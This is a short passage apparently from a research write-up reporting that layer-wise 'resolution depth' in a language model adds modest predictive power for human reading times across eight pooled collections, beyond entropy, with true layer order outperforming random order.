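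Across eight pooled collections of reading times, resolution depth improved the predictions by about a third as much as entropy did. The gain varied between collections, and there was no clear average gain in an analysis that treated the eight as a sample of possible collections ($p=0.37$). In the same analysis, the true layer order predicted reading times better than a random order did ($p=0.016$). The order of the layers can therefore carry information that single layers and the final output lack, although here the contribution was small and concerned human reading, not model failures.
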